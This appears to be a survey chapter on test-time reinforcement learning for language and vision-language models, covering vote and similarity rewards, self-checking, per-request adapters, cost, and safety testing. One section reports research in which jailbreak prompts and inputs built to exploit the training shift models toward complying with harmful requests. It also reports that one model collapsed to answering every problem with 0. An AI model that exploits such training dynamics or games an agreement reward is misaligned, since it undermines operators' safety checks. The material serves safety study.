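### Comparing free text

A program can still hold a kind of vote on open-ended text by measuring how similar the responses are. In *Semantic Voting* (2025), a small model converts each response into a vector, and a response's score is its average similarity to all the others:

sᵢ = average of sim(vᵢ, vⱼ) over every j ≠ i.

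Training then favours the responses closest to the other responses. Across several models and datasets, this method matched or beat methods in which the model grades its own responses, while using as little as 0.1% to 5% of the computation.

Scoring by similarity has the same weakness as voting. If most summaries of an article repeat the same misreading, a summary that avoids it is less similar to the others and scores lower.

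### Naming what is in an image

*TTRV* (Singh, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) trains vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on unlabelled test images. It rewards each answer by its share of the group's responses, as EMPO does. The paper reports average gains of 24.6% in recognising objects and 10.0% in answering other questions about images, over 16 datasets. The reward also includes the entropy of the group's answers, but GRPO cancels this term out because it is the same for every response in a group.

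The recognition tests were multiple choice, with four options. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) removed the options and asked the model for a short name for the main object. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 500 unlabelled images from each collection and tested it on other images from the same collection. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column shows their own method, which adds a judge trained on labelled images.

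| Images | Untrained | TTRV | TTRL | With judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 26.2 | 16.2 | 10.0 | 36.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 40.4 | 30.0 | 39.0 | 58.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 44.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 | 52.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.5 | 39.3 | 47.1 | 55.1 |
| DomainNet clipart | 74.3 | 71.2 | 72.9 | 83.4 |
| DomainNet painting | 67.3 | 68.5 | 69.9 | 78.0 |

TTRV made the model worse on five of the six collections. It made a second model, InternVL3.5-8B, worse on all six.

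One ImageNet-A photograph shows how this happens. Before training with TTRV, the model answered "bird" in 21 of 32 responses and the correct "hummingbird" in four. After training, all 32 were "bird". General words like "bird" are common answers to many different images, so training on one image can strengthen the same mistake on others. Over the whole test, the share of images with at least one correct answer in 32 responses fell from 61.5% to 36.6%.

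The test accepted only the exact class name, so "bird" counted as wrong even when it was correct but vague. Some of the lost accuracy therefore reflects less specific answers rather than failures to recognise the object. The model is still less useful to someone who wants to know the species.

In mathematics, multiple choice had the opposite effect, probably because it made wrong answers match more often. In object naming, wrong answers already tend to be the same few general words, and a list of specific labels rules those words out.

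Esmaeilkhani and Latecki's judge is an adapter on the same model, trained to predict whether a proposed answer fits the image. For recognition, the program adds the logarithm of the judge's odds for "yes" to the logarithm of the answer's vote share. "Hummingbird" therefore beats "bird" only if the judge's odds for it are more than 5.25 (21/4) times as high. The judge uses no labels for the new images, but it was trained with labels for other images, so the method isn't fully label-free.

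Agreement rewards did better on some other questions about images. On questions about book covers, TTRV raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 52.1% to 64.5%, and the judge raised it to 74.0%. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning*, found that such gains from agreement rewards came largely from putting answers into a standard form rather than correcting their content, which may explain much of TTRV's improvement.

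### Questions with several correct answers

Voting can keep a model accurate while removing most of the correct answers it could give. *MS-TTRL* tests this on tasks with a known, finite set of solutions. In one task, the model sees a small block structure from above and must propose heights for its stacks. Each stack can be one to three blocks high, so a view with three stacks fits 3³ = 27 structures.

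After TTRL, nearly all of Qwen3-1.7B's answers to this task were correct, but on average they covered only 9.1% of the valid structures because the model had converged on one answer per problem. When the program treated the two most common answers as correct, instead of only the most common one, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 22.1%, and coverage also fell.

MS-TTRL uses the model's own checks to decide which answers are correct and uses frequency only to encourage variety.

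1. The model checks each distinct answer eight times by working backward from the answer to the conditions in the question.
2. The program accepts an answer that passes at least seven checks and rejects one that passes four or fewer. It remembers these verdicts so that it doesn't have to repeat the checks.
3. An answer that passes five or six checks earns its pass rate as a reward, and the model checks it again when the problem comes back.
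4. An accepted answer earns 0.9 + 0.1·G/n, where G is the number of responses and n is the number that gave this answer.

If one accepted answer appears eight times among 16 responses and another appears once, their rewards are 1.1 and 2.5, respectively. The rarer answer gets the larger reward only because it also passed the checks.

On separate test problems, this raised coverage on the block task to 28.4% for Qwen3-1.7B and 57.1% for Qwen3-8B, both slightly higher than with training on true labels. Across four tasks and up to three models, it beat the better of two vote-based methods by an average of 19.1 points.

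The result was weaker on a fourth task, in which the model had to name numbers with a given property, such as primes within an interval. MS-TTRL covered 44.3% of the valid answers and TTRL 34.4%, but the untrained model covered more than either, so both methods reduced the variety of correct answers. The approach also depends on the model's ability to check its own answers, which is easier for a block structure than for a medical diagnosis or historical analysis.

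### Adapting an agent to one request

An agent is a model that acts by calling software functions, such as one that looks up an address. *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduced TT-SI, which adapts an agent to one request at a time without voting. The conference version, *TT-SI* (2026), reports the same average gain as the 2025 paper.

1. The program computes how probable the model finds each available function and scales these values to add up to 1. If the top two differ by less than 0.95, it counts the model as uncertain.
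2. For an uncertain request, the model writes one similar request and its own answer to it.
3. The program trains a low-rank adapter on this example for five passes, and the adapted model answers the original request.
4. The program removes the adapter before the next request.

If the best function has a value of 0.70 and the next has 0.20, the gap is 0.50 and the program trains an adapter. If the values are 0.98 and 0.01, the gap is 0.97 and the model answers directly. On SealTool, one of the four benchmarks, the threshold flagged 190 of 294 requests. These included 96% of the requests the model would have got wrong, but also about half of those it would have got right.

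The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the four benchmarks.

| | Without training | With TT-SI |
|---|---|---|
| One response | 54.7% | 60.1% |
| Majority vote of five responses | 58.1% | 61.9% |

TT-SI raised the score for a single response by 5.5 points, while voting over five responses raised it by 3.4 without training. The two methods also worked together, though the combined gain was smaller than the sum of the separate gains.

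Nobody checks the example that the model writes for itself, and the answer in it may be wrong. The gain probably doesn't come only from resolving doubt about which function to call. On SealTool, training only for requests the model was already certain about raised accuracy from 66.4% to 70.1%, while training only for the uncertain ones raised it to 72.4%. The model may also have learned the required format for a function call. Acikgoz and colleagues note that TT-SI can't supply facts the model never learned, which would have to come from a search or a database.

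### Harmful and harmless requests in the same stream

A model that keeps learning from its users also receives prompts its operator doesn't want it to learn from. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, simulated this with five instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used TTRL to train each model on a mixture of AMC mathematics problems and jailbreak prompts (requests designed to make a model comply with harmful instructions), with six jailbreak prompts for every ten problems. Another model then judged how often each trained model gave harmful responses to jailbreak prompts outside the training set.

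Across three sets of jailbreak prompts, the rate of harmful responses fell in 13 of 15 cases, stayed the same in one and rose in one. Most of the models already refused most of the prompts, and training strengthened the refusals. In the case that got worse, the model gave harmful responses to 82% of the prompts before training and 94% after.

Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL strengthens whichever behaviour already dominates, but two of their results don't fit this rule. One model went from 74% harmful responses to none, and another went from 90% to 88%. The voting method they describe may explain why. The program treated the last token of each response as the answer. Refusals often end in the same words, while harmful responses end in many different ways. If 20 of 32 responses comply with a request but all end differently, and the other 12 end with the same apology, the refusal wins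 the vote.

Fewer harmful responses didn't always mean better judgement. Accuracy on AMC was 1.5 to 14 points lower than after ordinary TTRL, even though the models had trained on the mathematics problems just as often. One model began answering many problems with a stock sentence that the answer was 0. A model that answered every request this way would be of little use, but it would seldom give a harmful response.

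Harmless requests had the opposite effect on safety. Khattar and colleagues replaced the jailbreak prompts with 50 ordinary instructions and ran the training again.

| Model | Harmful responses, before → after | AMC, ordinary TTRL | AMC, with added instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 27% → 38% | 14.8% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 22% → 25% | 37.7% | 33.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 9% → 22% | 11.0% | 6.2% |
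| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 4% → 20% | 31.5% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1% → 3% | 11.0% | 9.5% |

All five models became more willing to comply with harmful requests. Khattar and colleagues suggest that training rewarded them for following instructions in general, and that this carried over to instructions they should refuse. An operator who removed every harmful request from the stream would therefore still have to monitor the model's safety.

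Inputs designed to exploit the training did more damage, raising Llama 3 8B Instruct's rate of harmful responses from about 1% to 45% on one test. A filter that gave no reward unless the majority answer was a number kept one model stable when the stream contained ordinary jailbreak prompts, but it failed against the inputs designed to exploit the training.

The experiments used small models and an unusually high share of jailbreak prompts. A large service would probably receive a much smaller share, which might weaken the effect, but it would also keep training for far more than 350 steps.

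### Forgetting and resets

Training on one kind of question can damage skills that the training never tests. Jin and colleagues trained their small model on code, using the gap between the top two tokens as the reward. Between steps 80 and 105, the model's chance of solving an AIME 2024 problem within 32 attempts fell from 76.7% to 60.0%, a drop the reward would not have revealed. With the gold reward, its accuracy on AIME remained stable over the same steps.

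Saving earlier answers, as in PC-Dr.DPO, can stop a model from reversing a stable answer to a question it trains on, but it doesn't directly help with other subjects. Wang, Wang and colleagues note that, in practice, nobody knows in advance when a model will start to get worse. If a model learns continually, its training has no fixed end point, so its operator has to keep checking for signs of decline.

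TT-SI resets the model's weights after each request, which prevents the model from gradually getting worse and keeps one user's request from changing another user's answers. But the system has to train again whenever a similar request arrives.

### Delay and cost per request

On SealTool, TT-SI took an average of 7.3 seconds for a request it classed as uncertain. Measuring uncertainty took 0.9 seconds, writing the example 3.5, training 2.1 and answering 0.9. A request it classed as certain took 1.8 seconds. The average over all 294 requests was about 5.3 seconds, roughly six times as long as answering alone.

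These times exclude merging the adapter into the model, saving files and reloading the model. Acikgoz and colleagues say these operations caused most of the extra delay, although better software could reduce it. Their model had only 1.5 billion parameters.

TTRL is too slow to run between a user's question and its answer. Even a model with 1.7 billion parameters needed at least 28 minutes of training per task, and MS-TTRL took about 23% longer than TTRL in total. Both used more than 100 gigabytes of GPU memory at peak, although the weights take only about 3.4 gigabytes at 16 bits each. An operator could train overnight on collected questions and use the new weights the next day, but the people who asked those questions would get their answers too late.

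### Safety tests for a changing model

A safety test result applies only to the weights tested and may not hold after further training. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct gave harmful responses to 4% of one set of jailbreak prompts before training and 20% after training on mathematics and harmless instructions. Training on mathematics alone usually changed the rate by no more than three percentage points, but on another set of prompts it cut the same model's rate from 35% to 5%. The size and direction of the change are hard to predict from the training questions.

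If updates build up, the operator can repeat a fixed set of safety tests after each one and restore the last version that passed if the new version fails. The tests have to run before users receive the new weights, and they detect only the kinds of bad behaviour they cover.

TT-SI restores the original weights after each request, but it still needs testing because the temporary weights produce the answer. On SealTool, it created 190 temporary versions of the model and used each for a single request. Testing every version before it answers would take far longer than answering. Testers would instead have to examine the update procedure by adapting the model to many kinds of requests, including hostile ones, and measuring how the adapted versions behave.
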